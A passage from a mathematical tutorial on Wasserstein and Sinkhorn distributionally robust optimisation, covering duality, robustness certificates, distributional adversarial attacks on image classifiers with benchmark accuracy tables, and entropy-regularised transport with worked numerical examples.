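The multiplier $\lambda = 1/0.9$ is optimal for every budget $\rho$ from 0.2, enough to flip the first two points, to 0.5, enough to flip all three. If we fix $\lambda$ instead of $\rho$, the attacker uses 0.2 of budget when $\lambda$ is slightly above $1/0.9$ and 0.5 when it is slightly below. Training methods that fix $\lambda$ therefore give up direct control over $\rho$.

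### Why n + 1 points are enough

The break-even argument also shows that a worst distribution needs at most $n+1$ support points. At the optimal $\lambda$, mass from each data point goes only to positions that maximise $f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)$. Where several positions tie, we first send all of that point's mass to the one with the smallest $c(z_i,z)$. We then switch the points one at a time to their tied position with the largest $c(z_i,z)$, until the next switch would exceed the budget, and split that point's mass between its two positions. The other $n-1$ points each send all their mass to a single position, so there are at most $n+1$ positions in total.

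According to Kuhn and colleagues, Wozabal proved a bound of $n+3$ points in 2012, Owhadi and Scovel reduced it to $n+2$, and Gao and Kleywegt reduced it to $n+1$. If the loss is concave and the data space is convex and bounded, $n$ points are enough, because replacing two destinations with their average cannot lower the expected loss or, when the cost function is convex, raise the transport cost.

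A worst distribution does not always exist. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with one data point at 0, a loss of $\max(0,z-1)$, a transport cost equal to distance and a budget of $\rho$. Moving a fraction $1/k$ of the mass to $k\rho$ uses the whole budget and, for large $k$, gives an expected loss of $\rho-1/k$. As $k$ grows, the expected loss approaches $\rho$ but never reaches it, and the moved mass goes off to infinity. This problem does not arise for images because their pixel values are bounded.

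### When the inner maximum is tractable

The hard step left in the dual is maximising $f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)$ over $z$ for each data point. For a neural network, gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one, as PGD can. The computed dual value is then too small and may be below the true worst case, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. If the maximisation is exact, a poor choice of $\lambda$ makes the bound looser but still valid.

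Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn solve the problem for losses that are the maximum of $K$ concave functions, with a norm as the cost. At each data point, each concave piece gives a concave maximisation problem, and the attacker takes the best of the $K$ answers. All $nK$ problems and the choice of $\lambda$ fit into one finite convex program. A second program constructs the worst distribution, or a sequence approaching it, by splitting each data point into at most $K$ parts. One could in principle write the scores of a ReLU network in this form, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

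Linear classifiers are simpler. Take labels $y=\pm1$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\langle\theta,x\rangle})$, inputs that can be any vector, and a norm as the cost. Let $\|\theta\|_*$ be the most that $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ can change when $x$ moves by one unit. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*$, moving never pays, and the inner maximum is just the original loss. If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_*$, moving ever farther in the worst direction gives an unlimited gain. The best price is therefore $\|\theta\|_*$, and the worst-case loss is

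$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle}\big)+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

So robust training of this model is ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. With weights $(3,-4)$, the penalty is $5\rho$ if the cost is Euclidean distance and $7\rho$ if it is $\ell_\infty$ distance.

| Loss as a function of the input | Transport cost | How to find the inner maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of a few concave functions | A norm | Finite convex program (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn) |
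| Maximum of a few linear functions, on a polytope | $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm | Linear program (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn) |
| Zero-one loss | Any for which the distance to the nearest error is known | $\max(0,1-\lambda d)$ (Blanchet and Murthy) |
| Logistic loss of a linear model | A norm, with unrestricted inputs | Original loss if $\lambda\ge\Vert\theta\Vert_*$, otherwise infinite |
| Some other losses of linear models | Cost or loss may be nonconvex, but not both | Gradient methods in some cases (Shafiee and colleagues) |
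| Smooth loss, including some neural networks | Strongly convex, with a high enough price | Gradient ascent to a single peak (Sinha and colleagues) |

### Fixing a high price

Sinha and colleagues' method, from 2017, was an early attempt to use this duality for deep networks. They gave up on choosing $\rho$ in advance and trained against an attacker who pays a fixed price:

1. Choose $\lambda$ and keep it fixed throughout training.
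2. Draw a training example $z_i$ and climb $\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)$ by gradient ascent, starting from $z_i$. Call the end point $\hat z$. (Their experiments used 15 steps.)
3. Update the weights with the gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed example, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat z)$, and return to step 2.

The update in step 3 can treat $\hat z$ as fixed because, when the maximum is unique, a small shift in $\hat z$ has no first-order effect on the value being maximised. The procedure resembles adversarial training with PGD, but it uses a penalty to keep the perturbed input near the original, whereas PGD clips the perturbation at a radius. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods of the time.

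Step 2 is reliable when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is large. Suppose the loss is smooth in the input, meaning its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most $L$ in any direction. With cost $c=\tfrac12\|z-z_i\|^2$, the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the curvature in every direction. If $\lambda>L$, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere by at least $\lambda-L$, so it is strongly concave and gradient ascent converges quickly to its only maximum.

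For example, the function $f(z)=\sin z$ has $L=1$. If the starting point is 0 and $\lambda=2$, the penalised function is $\sin z-z^2$, which has a single peak, at about 0.45. If $\lambda=0.1$, it is $\sin z-0.05z^2$, which has several peaks, including one near 1.43 and a much lower one near 7.07.

The same condition keeps the perturbations small. At the peak, the slope of the loss must balance the slope of the penalty, so

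$$\nabla f(\hat z)=\lambda(\hat z-z_i)\quad\text{and}\quad\|\hat z-z_i\|=\frac{\|\nabla f(\hat z)\|}{\lambda}<\frac{\|\nabla f(\hat z)\|}{L}.$$

Raising the transport penalty to guarantee a single peak therefore shortens the attacker's moves. A network whose loss curves sharply needs a large penalty, so the guarantee covers only a small budget. ReLU networks have no finite $L$ in general because their gradients jump, so Sinha and colleagues used the smoother ELU instead.

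### What the certificate guarantees

Weak duality turns the quantities computed in training into a certificate, that is, a proven upper bound on the loss under attack. Let $\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)$ be the inner maximum for data point $z_i$. With high probability over the draw of the training sample,

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\lambda(\theta;z_i)+e_n,$$

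where $P$ is the true distribution and $e_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound holds for every $\rho$. Apart from $e_n$, it is exact for the training sample when $\rho$ equals the average cost $\hat\rho$ of the perturbations that the attacker makes at price $\lambda$. If $\lambda=2$, the inner maxima average 0.10 and $\hat\rho=0.02$, the first two terms add up to 0.14, which is the exact worst case on the sample for that budget. For a budget of 0.04 they give 0.18, which may be loose.

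The sampling error is a serious weakness. It depends on the complexity of the whole class of networks, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical uses. They omit it from their plots of the certificate. Computing the first two terms on a test set avoids the error, but the guarantee then covers only attacks on those examples.

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues' network had at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed digits, and it resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained with the fast gradient method or PGD. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the true maximum, so the experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. When they halved the penalty on perturbations to train against larger ones, the loss was not strongly concave for more than 10% of the data, and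 the advantage over the other methods mostly disappeared. Against large $\ell_\infty$ attacks, their network did worse than networks trained specifically for the $\ell_\infty$ distance. They describe their method as a heuristic for large perturbations.

They also applied the penalised attack to reinforcement learning, in a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 400 time steps. The attacker perturbed the state that followed each action. When the pole was twice as heavy as in training, an ordinary agent kept it up for 150 steps on average and the robustly trained agent for 334.

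### Regularisation and equilibrium

The weight penalty for linear classifiers is a special case of a more general bound. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of transport cost. At price $\lambda=\Lambda$, no move can pay for itself, so each inner maximum is the original loss. Weak duality then gives

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[f(z)]\le\frac1n\sum_i f(z_i)+\Lambda\rho.$$

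When the transport cost is distance, $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is its steepest slope. Shafiee and colleagues (*Operations Research*, 2025) extend this kind of bound to other transport costs. Their upper bound adds penalties on the size of the loss's first and higher derivatives. A model whose loss has small derivatives is therefore robust, but a model whose loss has large derivatives may be robust too, because the bound can be far above the true worst case.

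Their other main result treats DRO as a zero-sum game between a modeller who chooses $\theta$ and an opponent, "nature", who chooses $Q$. In a Nash equilibrium $(\theta^*,Q^*)$, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta^*;z)]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta^*;z)]\le\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell(\theta;z)]\quad\text{for all }\theta\text{ and all }Q\text{ in the ball}.$$

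The left inequality means that $Q^*$ is a worst distribution for the model $\theta^*$, and the right one means that no other model in the class does better on $Q^*$. An ordinary adversarial attack only has to meet the first condition, so another model may do well on the examples it produces.

Shafiee and colleagues computed both kinds of attack in an image classification task. The images from an ordinary best response could fool only the algorithm, while those from nature's equilibrium strategy could also deceive a human. The equilibrium images are therefore informative about the features that separate the classes, but it is less safe to assume that their original labels are still correct. The method finds an equilibrium by solving a finite convex program, which requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters. Deep networks don't satisfy this condition.

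### Bracketing the worst case for neural networks

The Lipschitz bound can be loose because the loss may be steepest where an attacker has no reason to go. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a single data point at 2 and a loss that equals $|x|$ up to $|x|=1$ and $\tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12$ beyond. With distance as the transport cost, the steepest slope of 1 gives a bound of $\rho$ on the increase in loss, but the worst-case increase is only $\rho/2$.

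They try to trap the true value between two bounds. A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of cells, so its steepest slope is the largest among the cells. This gives an upper bound of the form

$$\text{average loss}+\Lambda\rho,\qquad \Lambda=2^{1/a}\max_{\text{cells}}\|J\|,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the class scores in a cell, $\|J\|$ is a matching matrix norm, and $a$ identifies the $\ell_a$ distance used as the cost. For the lower bound, they look for a cell that extends to infinity and a direction within it along which a wrong class's score gains on the correct one as fast as possible. Sending a tiny fraction of one data point's mass very far in that direction uses the budget $\rho$ and raises the expected loss by about $\Lambda'\rho$, where $\Lambda'$ is the rate of gain. When $\Lambda'=\Lambda$, the bounds meet and give the exact worst case.

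They show the bounds meeting only for a toy classifier with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Checking every cell of a large network is impractical. The lower bound also fails for images, because it sends mass far outside the range of valid pixel values.

Le and colleagues state similar bounds for networks with smooth units, using the steepest slope anywhere for both the upper and lower bounds. The lower bound is false in general. For example, a network whose two class scores are 0 and $\tanh x$ has a cross-entropy loss of at most $\log(1+e)\approx1.31$, but the stated lower bound rises without limit as $\rho$ grows.

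Their attacks are more useful in practice. The simpler one, WDA, leaves part of each image's mass in place and moves the rest farther than a pointwise attack could. The stronger one, WDA++, spends the budget on the images closest to an error first, much like the attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. The table gives accuracy (%) for four networks from RobustBench, with the same nominal size $\delta$ for every attack in a row:

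| Dataset and network | Distance and $\delta$ | No attack | AutoAttack (pointwise) | W-PGD, $p=2$ | WDA++, $p=2$ | WDA++, $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 58.71 | 46.46 | 32.90 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | $\ell_2$, 1/2 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 70.09 | 66.73 | 55.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 24.64 | 10.85 | 6.71 |
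| ImageNet, Swin-L | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 48.68 | 30.96 | 17.96 |

Most of the drop in accuracy from AutoAttack to WDA++ comes from the change in what the attacker may do. When Le and colleagues restricted WDA to pointwise attacks on the first network, accuracy was 74.05%, so the attack was slightly weaker than AutoAttack, which left accuracy at 73.71%. The 32.90% accuracy under WDA++ therefore doesn't mean that AutoAttack missed 40 points' worth of pointwise adversarial examples.

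These figures do not complete the bracket either, because they measure accuracy while the certificate bounds cross-entropy. Certifying accuracy would require a verified distance for each image within which no error exists. Using those distances as $d$ in $\max(0,1-\lambda d)$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. In the three-point example, if a verifier could guarantee distances of only 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6, the best $\lambda$ would be $1/0.6$ and the certified error would be at most 0.92, compared with the true worst case of 0.78.

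## What does an entropy term do to a transport problem?

The only hard step left in the dual formula is finding the best attack on each input. An entropy term replaces the maximum over attacks with a smooth maximum, whose solution is an explicit probability distribution over them.

Machine-learning researchers first used the entropy term to compute the transport cost between two known distributions. This use and the later one in robust optimisation are both called "Sinkhorn", but Wang and colleagues warn that they are different computational tasks, and that the usual methods for the first do not solve the second. In robust optimisation, only the starting distribution is known, and the attacker chooses where to move the mass to raise the loss.

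### Both ends fixed

Suppose that source $i$ holds mass $a_i$, target $j$ must receive mass $b_j$, and moving one unit between them costs $C_{ij}$. A plan $P$ lists how much mass takes each route. The regularised problem is

$$\min_P\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\tau\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jP_{ij}=a_i,\quad\sum_iP_{ij}=b_j.$$

The second sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, so it is lower when the mass is spread over more routes. Without it, the problem is a linear program, and with $d$ sources and $d$ targets, some optimal plan uses at most $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ possible routes.

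With $\tau>0$, every route carries some mass. The slope of $p\log p$ is $\log p+1$, which falls to minus infinity as $p$ approaches zero, so putting a little mass on an unused route always lowers the objective. The solution is also unique, because $p\log p$ is strictly convex.

To find the solution, we attach a multiplier $g_i$ to each row constraint and $h_j$ to each column constraint, and set the derivative with respect to $P_{ij}$ to zero:

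$$C_{ij}+\tau(\log P_{ij}+1)-g_i-h_j=0.$$

Solving for $P_{ij}$ gives

$$P_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-C_{ij}/\tau}\,v_j,\qquad u_i=e^{g_i/\tau-1},\quad v_j=e^{h_j/\tau}.$$

The plan is a row factor times $\exp(-\text{cost}/\tau)$ times a column factor. Only the factors are unknown, so $n$ sources and $m$ targets leave $n+m$ numbers to find, where the plan itself has $nm$. Sinkhorn scaling finds them by correcting the rows and columns in turn:

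```
input: row sums a, column sums b, costs C, temperature τ
K ← exp(−C/τ), entry by entry
v ← (1, …, 1)
repeat
    u ← a / (K v)       # makes the row sums equal a
    v ← b / (Kᵀ u)      # makes the column sums equal b
until the row sums of diag(u) K diag(v) are close enough to a
return P = diag(u) K diag(v)
```

The divisions are entry by entry. Correcting the columns disturbs the rows, but the disturbance shrinks with each round. Each round needs only two multiplications by the matrix $K$, which graphics processors do quickly.

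Take two sources with masses 0.6 and 0.4 and two targets that must each receive 0.5. Staying in place costs 0, crossing over costs 1, and $\tau=0.5$. The matrix $K$ then has 1 on the diagonal and $e^{-2}\approx0.135$ elsewhere. In the first round, both entries of $Kv$ are 1.135, so $u=(0.528,\,0.352)$. The columns now add up to 0.576 and 0.424, so $v=(0.868,\,1.180)$. The later rounds repeat these two steps:

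| Plan | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 | Row sums | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.416 | 0.543, 0.457 | 0.126 |
| After round 2 | 0.467 | 0.102 | 0.033 | 0.398 | 0.569, 0.431 | 0.135 |
| After round 3 | 0.470 | 0.113 | 0.030 | 0.387 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.142 |
| Limit | 0.474 | 0.126 | 0.026 | 0.374 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.152 |
| Exact optimum ($\tau=0$) | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.100 |

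Each round roughly halves the error in the row sums. The limit has a transport cost of 0.152 because some mass crosses in both directions, whereas the exact plan moves only the surplus 0.1 from source 1 to target 2. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.25 reduces the cost to 0.101, and raising it to 1 increases the cost to 0.281. As $\tau$ grows further, the cost approaches 0.5, the cost of the independent plan $P_{ij}=a_ib_j$, in which a unit's destination does not depend on its source.

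Papers differ in which number they call the distance. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) reports the transport cost alone, which is 0.152 here. Wang and colleagues include the entropy term, which gives 0.296 if we measure entropy relative to the independent plan.

The method is much older than its use in machine learning. According to the textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the iterations appeared in work by Yule (1912) and Kruithof (1937), and Sinkhorn is usually credited with proving in 1964 that they converge. Transport planners adopted the entropy term in the 1960s because real traffic spreads over more routes than the minimum-cost plan would use.

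Cuturi's paper made the method popular in machine learning. He argued that a smooth, plausible plan is more informative than an extreme one, and tested this on MNIST digits by treating each image as a distribution of brightness over a 20-by-20 grid. Classifiers based on the regularised distance, with 20 rounds of scaling, made fewer errors than those based on the exact transport distance. The regularised distances stayed about 10% above the exact ones even at low temperatures, and Cuturi did not think a closer match was desirable.

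Very low temperatures cause numerical trouble. In the example, $\tau=0.001$ makes the off-diagonal entries of $K$ equal to $e^{-1000}$, which rounds to zero in double precision. The algorithm then cannot move the surplus, so it alternates for ever between a plan with the correct row sums and one with the correct column sums. In larger problems, whole rows can round to zero and cause a division by zero. Storing the logarithms of $u$ and $v$ avoids much of this trouble, but convergence still tends to slow down as $\tau$ falls.

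### Only the starting point fixed

The attacker's problem has no column constraints. For a data point $z_i$, let $G(z)=f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)$ be the net gain from moving it to $z$, that is, the loss there minus the charge for transport. The attacker chooses a distribution $Q$ of destinations, and pays an entropy charge for departing from a reference measure $\nu$:

$$\max_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[G(z)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)\Big\}=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e^{G(z)/\tau}\big].$$

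The solution is the Gibbs law $Q^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each destination by the exponential of its net gain over the temperature:

$$\frac{dQ^*}{d\nu}(z)=\frac{e^{G(z)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{G/\tau}]}.$$

For a pointwise attacker, $\nu$ covers only the ball of radius $r$ around the input, and moves inside the ball incur no transport penalty, so $G$ is just the loss. The best regularised value is then $\tau$ times the logarithm of the average of $\exp(\text{loss}/\tau)$. Meunier and colleagues use this form and prove that it tends to the ordinary worst-case loss as $\tau$ goes to zero.

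The proof compares an arbitrary attack $Q$ with the Gibbs law. Taking logarithms in the definition of $Q^*$ gives $\log(dQ^*/d\nu)=G/\tau-\log\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{G/\tau}]$, and therefore

$$\begin{aligned}\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)&=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ^*}{d\nu}\Big]\\&=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[e^{G/\tau}\big]-\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[G]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)\Big).\end{aligned}$$

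The left side is never negative, and it is zero only if $Q=Q^*$. So no attack can exceed the value given by the formula, and only the Gibbs law attains it. The left side measures how far any other attack falls below that value.

*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives essentially this proof for finite sets. According to *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017), the principle goes back to Gibbs's work on statistical physics, and Kullback and Sanov gave rigorous versions. Economists use a version with a minimum in place of the maximum to describe a cautious decision-maker who doubts a probability model. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) relies on the same gap formula in that setting.

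Suppose an attacker has three candidate attacks on one input, with losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the reference measure gives each a weight of 1/3. At $\tau=1$, the smoothed value is

$$\log\frac{e^{1}+e^{0.9}+e^{0}}{3}=\log 2.059=0.722.$$

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 6.178, gives the attack probabilities 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. Lower temperatures concentrate the attack on the highest loss:

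| $\tau$ | Smoothed value | Expected loss | Probability of loss 1.0 | Probability of loss 0.9 | Probability of loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.921 | 0.973 | 0.73 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.989 | 1.000 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The smoothed value is the expected loss minus the entropy penalty. At $\tau=1$, always using the strongest attack scores $1-\log3=-0.10$, because putting all the probability on one of three candidates incurs a penalty of $\log3$. Choosing uniformly incurs no penalty and scores 0.633. The Gibbs law scores 0.722 by favouring the two strong attacks while still giving the weak one some probability.

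This attack is spread out because an exponential is never zero, so every candidate with positive reference weight has positive probability. The spread comes from the entropy term and does not make the attack stronger. If two attacks tie for the highest loss, an unregularised attacker may mix them in any ratio, but the Gibbs law splits the probability in proportion to their reference weights at every temperature.

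Smoothing also helps with training. The gradient of the hard maximum comes from the worst attack alone, so it can jump when an update makes a different attack the worst one. The gradient of the smoothed value averages the gradients at all the attacks, weighted by the Gibbs law. In the example at $\tau=1$, those weights are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and they change gradually as the losses change.

### Why the attacker needs no scaling iterations

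Sinkhorn scaling has to repeat its steps because each column correction makes the row sums wrong again. The attacker's problem has no column sums to match, so normalising each row once solves it.

The two-by-two example shows how the attacker's problem and the fixed-target problem are related. Let the transport price be 1 and the temperature 0.5, let the reference measure weight the two targets equally, and suppose the loss is 0.337 higher at target 2 than at target 1. The Gibbs laws for the two sources give the limiting plan in the table above, with 0.5 arriving at each target. If the loss is 1 higher at target 2, 0.693 of the mass arrives there and 0.307 at target 1. The loss therefore determines the column sums in the attacker's problem. The fixed-target problem works in reverse, starting from known column sums, and the multipliers $h_j$ that Sinkhorn scaling finds are the losses that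 would produce them.

The name "Sinkhorn" sometimes appears where no scaling takes place. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, define a "Sinkhorn outlier energy" as the regularised cost of connecting one new point to $n$ data points whose weights are free. Only the new point's mass is fixed, so the best weights are proportional to $\exp(-\text{distance}/\tau)$, and the energy is $-\tau$ times the logarithm of the average of those exponentials. They use it to generate unusual test data. With squared Euclidean distance, it ranks points from the densest regions to the emptiest, in the same order as a Gaussian kernel density estimate.

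### The choice of reference measure

When both marginals are fixed, entropy can be measured relative to $a_i'b_j'$, for any positive distributions $a'$ and $b'$, without changing the optimal plan. Changing the reference measure only adds a term that depends on the plan's row and column sums, which are the same for every allowed plan. Peyré (2025) proves this in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* and cautions that the choice of reference matters when the marginals are not fixed.

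The attacker's target distribution is free, so the reference measure changes both the attack and its value. If the three candidates have reference weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the smoothed value at $\tau=1$ falls from 0.722 to 0.276, and the harmless attack gets a probability of 0.61. Lowering the temperature mostly reverses this effect, and at $\tau=0.01$ the value is 0.977. But if the reference measure gives the strongest attack no weight, the attacker can never use it, and the value approaches only 0.9 as $\tau$ approaches 0.

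For images, a natural reference measure is the uniform distribution on the ball of allowed perturbations. It excludes no allowed perturbation, but strong attacks may occupy a tiny fraction of a ball with thousands of dimensions. The attacker then needs a very low temperature to concentrate on them, and random draws from the reference measure will rarely include one.

One can also build the transport cost into the reference measure. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write the attacker's law as a "distance" distribution times the exponential of the scaled loss. With squared Euclidean distance, the distance distribution is a Gaussian centred on the original image. Using that Gaussian as the reference measure with zero transport cost gives the same attack as using a uniform reference measure with a quadratic transport cost. A wider Gaussian corresponds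 to a lower transport cost.

The training method weights each sampled attack by $\exp(-\text{loss}/\tau)$, which cancels the exponential in the Gibbs law. With enough samples, the objective becomes the average loss under Gaussian noise, with no extra weight on damaging perturbations. This fits the aim of making errors rare under random perturbations, but it is a much weaker requirement than resisting the worst attack. The average loss under the Gibbs law approaches the same value as the temperature $\tau$ grows, because the law then stays close to the reference measure.

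Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, illustrate a similar drift with two data points in the plane and a standard Gaussian as the reference. Without entropy, the worst distribution is concentrated on two points. With entropy, it covers the whole plane, and a larger entropy weight moves it closer to the Gaussian. They consider this useful when data are scarce, because the reference measure can encode prior knowledge about the noise in a system. For an attacker, however, a badly chosen reference measure moves the attack away from the most damaging inputs. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference measure that is easy to sample from and covers everything the true distribution might produce, such as a Gaussian for continuous data.

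A smoothed loss can lie below or above the worst case, depending on the total weight of the reference measure. Some papers add the plain entropy of the attack, which gives each candidate a weight of 1 and turns the average in the formula into a sum. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from this version to find a worst-case mixture of groups. The attack probabilities stay the same, but the value rises by $\tau\log m$ for $m$ candidates. In the three-attack example at $\tau=1$, it rises from 0.722 to 1.821, above the true maximum of 1.0.

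## How does distributionally robust optimisation work with an entropy-smoothed set?

The Gibbs law gives the best regularised attack for a fixed transport penalty and temperature. Sinkhorn DRO returns to a fixed limit and includes the entropy penalty in the ambiguity set, so a single limit restricts both how far the attacker moves the data and how concentrated the attack distribution is. Wang and colleagues submitted the method to *Operations Research* in 2021, and the journal published it in October 2025.

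### The ball and its dual

The regularised transport distance from the data to a distribution $Q$ is

$$W_{c,\tau}(\hat P_n,Q)=\min_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,z)]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat P_n\otimes\nu)\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ runs over the transport plans from $\hat P_n$ to $Q$, and $\hat P_n\otimes\nu$ is the plan that sends every data point's mass to destinations drawn from the reference measure $\nu$. The Sinkhorn ball contains every $Q$ with $W_{c,\tau}(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho$.

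As in the unregularised problem, the attacker chooses a distribution of destinations $Q_i$ for each data point $z_i$:

$$\max_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[f(z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i,z)]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,\nu)\Big)\le\rho.$$

A price $\lambda$ on the budget separates the problem into $n$ small ones. Each is the Gibbs problem of the previous section, but at temperature $\lambda\tau$, because the price now applies to the entropy charge as well. Substituting the log-average-exponential formula gives the dual:

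$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac{\lambda\tau}{n}\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{f(z)-\lambda c(z_i,z)}{\lambda\tau}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Weak duality makes this an upper bound for every $\lambda$, and the best $\lambda$ closes the gap. When that $\lambda$ is positive, the slope of the dual objective there is zero. The slope equals $\rho$ minus the amount of the budget that the Gibbs laws use, so they use all of it. They are therefore a permitted attack, and their expected loss equals the dual value.

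Wang and colleagues prove this for any measurable loss and almost any transport cost. One condition is that the cost is finite for almost every destination drawn from $\nu$. With a label-preserving cost, the reference measure must therefore keep each example's label and randomise only the input.

As $\tau$ goes to zero, the dual objective becomes the Wasserstein one, with the maximum taken over the support of $\nu$. For positive $\tau$, the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example with a loss of $z^2$ and a cost of $|z|$, the Wasserstein worst case is infinite. With a standard Gaussian as $\nu$ and a large enough budget, the Sinkhorn worst case is finite, because the Gaussian's thin tails impose a large penalty on sending mass far away.

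### When the ball is empty

Even an attacker who ignores the loss has to spend something. Keeping all the mass at its starting point saves on transport but incurs a large entropy charge, and spreading it out does the reverse. The cheapest compromise costs $-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{-c(z_i,z)/\tau}]$ for data point $z_i$. Subtracting the average of these costs from the budget gives the corrected radius:

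$$\bar\rho=\rho+\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_i\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\big[e^{-c(z_i,z)/\tau}\big].$$

The ball is empty if $\bar\rho<0$.

Suppose the only data point is at 0, where the classifier is right, and the only other position is at 1, where it is wrong. The transport cost is distance, and $\nu$ gives each position half the weight. Without entropy, a budget of $\rho=0.3$ allows a worst-case error of 0.3.

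| $\tau$ | Smallest budget for a non-empty ball | Worst-case error with $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.283 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.380 | Ball is empty |

At $\tau=0.5$, leaving all the mass at 0 gives a distance of $0.5\log2=0.347$, which is over the budget, so the data distribution lies outside the ball centred on it. This nonzero distance from the distribution to itself also weakens statistical guarantees. According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), the regularised worst case on a sample bounds only a proxy for the true expected loss.

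Cescon and colleagues prove that when $\nu$ is a probability distribution, the Sinkhorn ball lies inside the transport ball with the same $\rho$ and shrinks as $\tau$ rises. In the limit it contains only $\nu$, or nothing if the average cost of moving the data to $\nu$ exceeds $\rho$. The Sinkhorn worst case can therefore be lower than the Wasserstein worst case with the same budget, but not higher, so it doesn't certify robustness against a Wasserstein attacker with that budget. This ordering can fail if $\nu$ is Lebesgue measure (ordinary volume), which Wang and colleagues use in their experiments, because the entropy term can then be negative.

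### Clouds around the data

The cheapest compromise for each data point is a probability distribution around it, the kernel $K_i$, whose density relative to $\nu$ is proportional to $e^{-c(z_i,z)/\tau}$. If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and $\nu$ is Lebesgue measure, $K_i$ is a Gaussian centred on $z_i$ with variance $\tau$ in each coordinate. Rewriting the budget in terms of these kernels gives

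$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,K_i)\le\frac{\bar\rho}{\tau}.$$

Sinkhorn DRO first turns each data point into a cloud of noisy copies, then lets the attacker reweight the copies within each cloud under a shared relative-entropy budget. The clouds supply new inputs, which a KL ball around the raw data does not contain. When $\bar\rho=0$, the attacker cannot reweight anything, and the method is ordinary training on the noisy copies.

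In high dimensions, the Gaussian clouds are large even when $\tau$ is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so Gaussian noise with variance $\tau$ in each value has a typical length of $\sqrt{3072\,\tau}$. At $\tau=0.01$, that is about 5.5, eleven times the $\ell_2$ radius of 1/2 common in robustness tests. A typical length of 1/2 requires $\tau\approx8\times10^{-5}$.

If the best price $\lambda^*$ is positive, the worst-case distribution has the density

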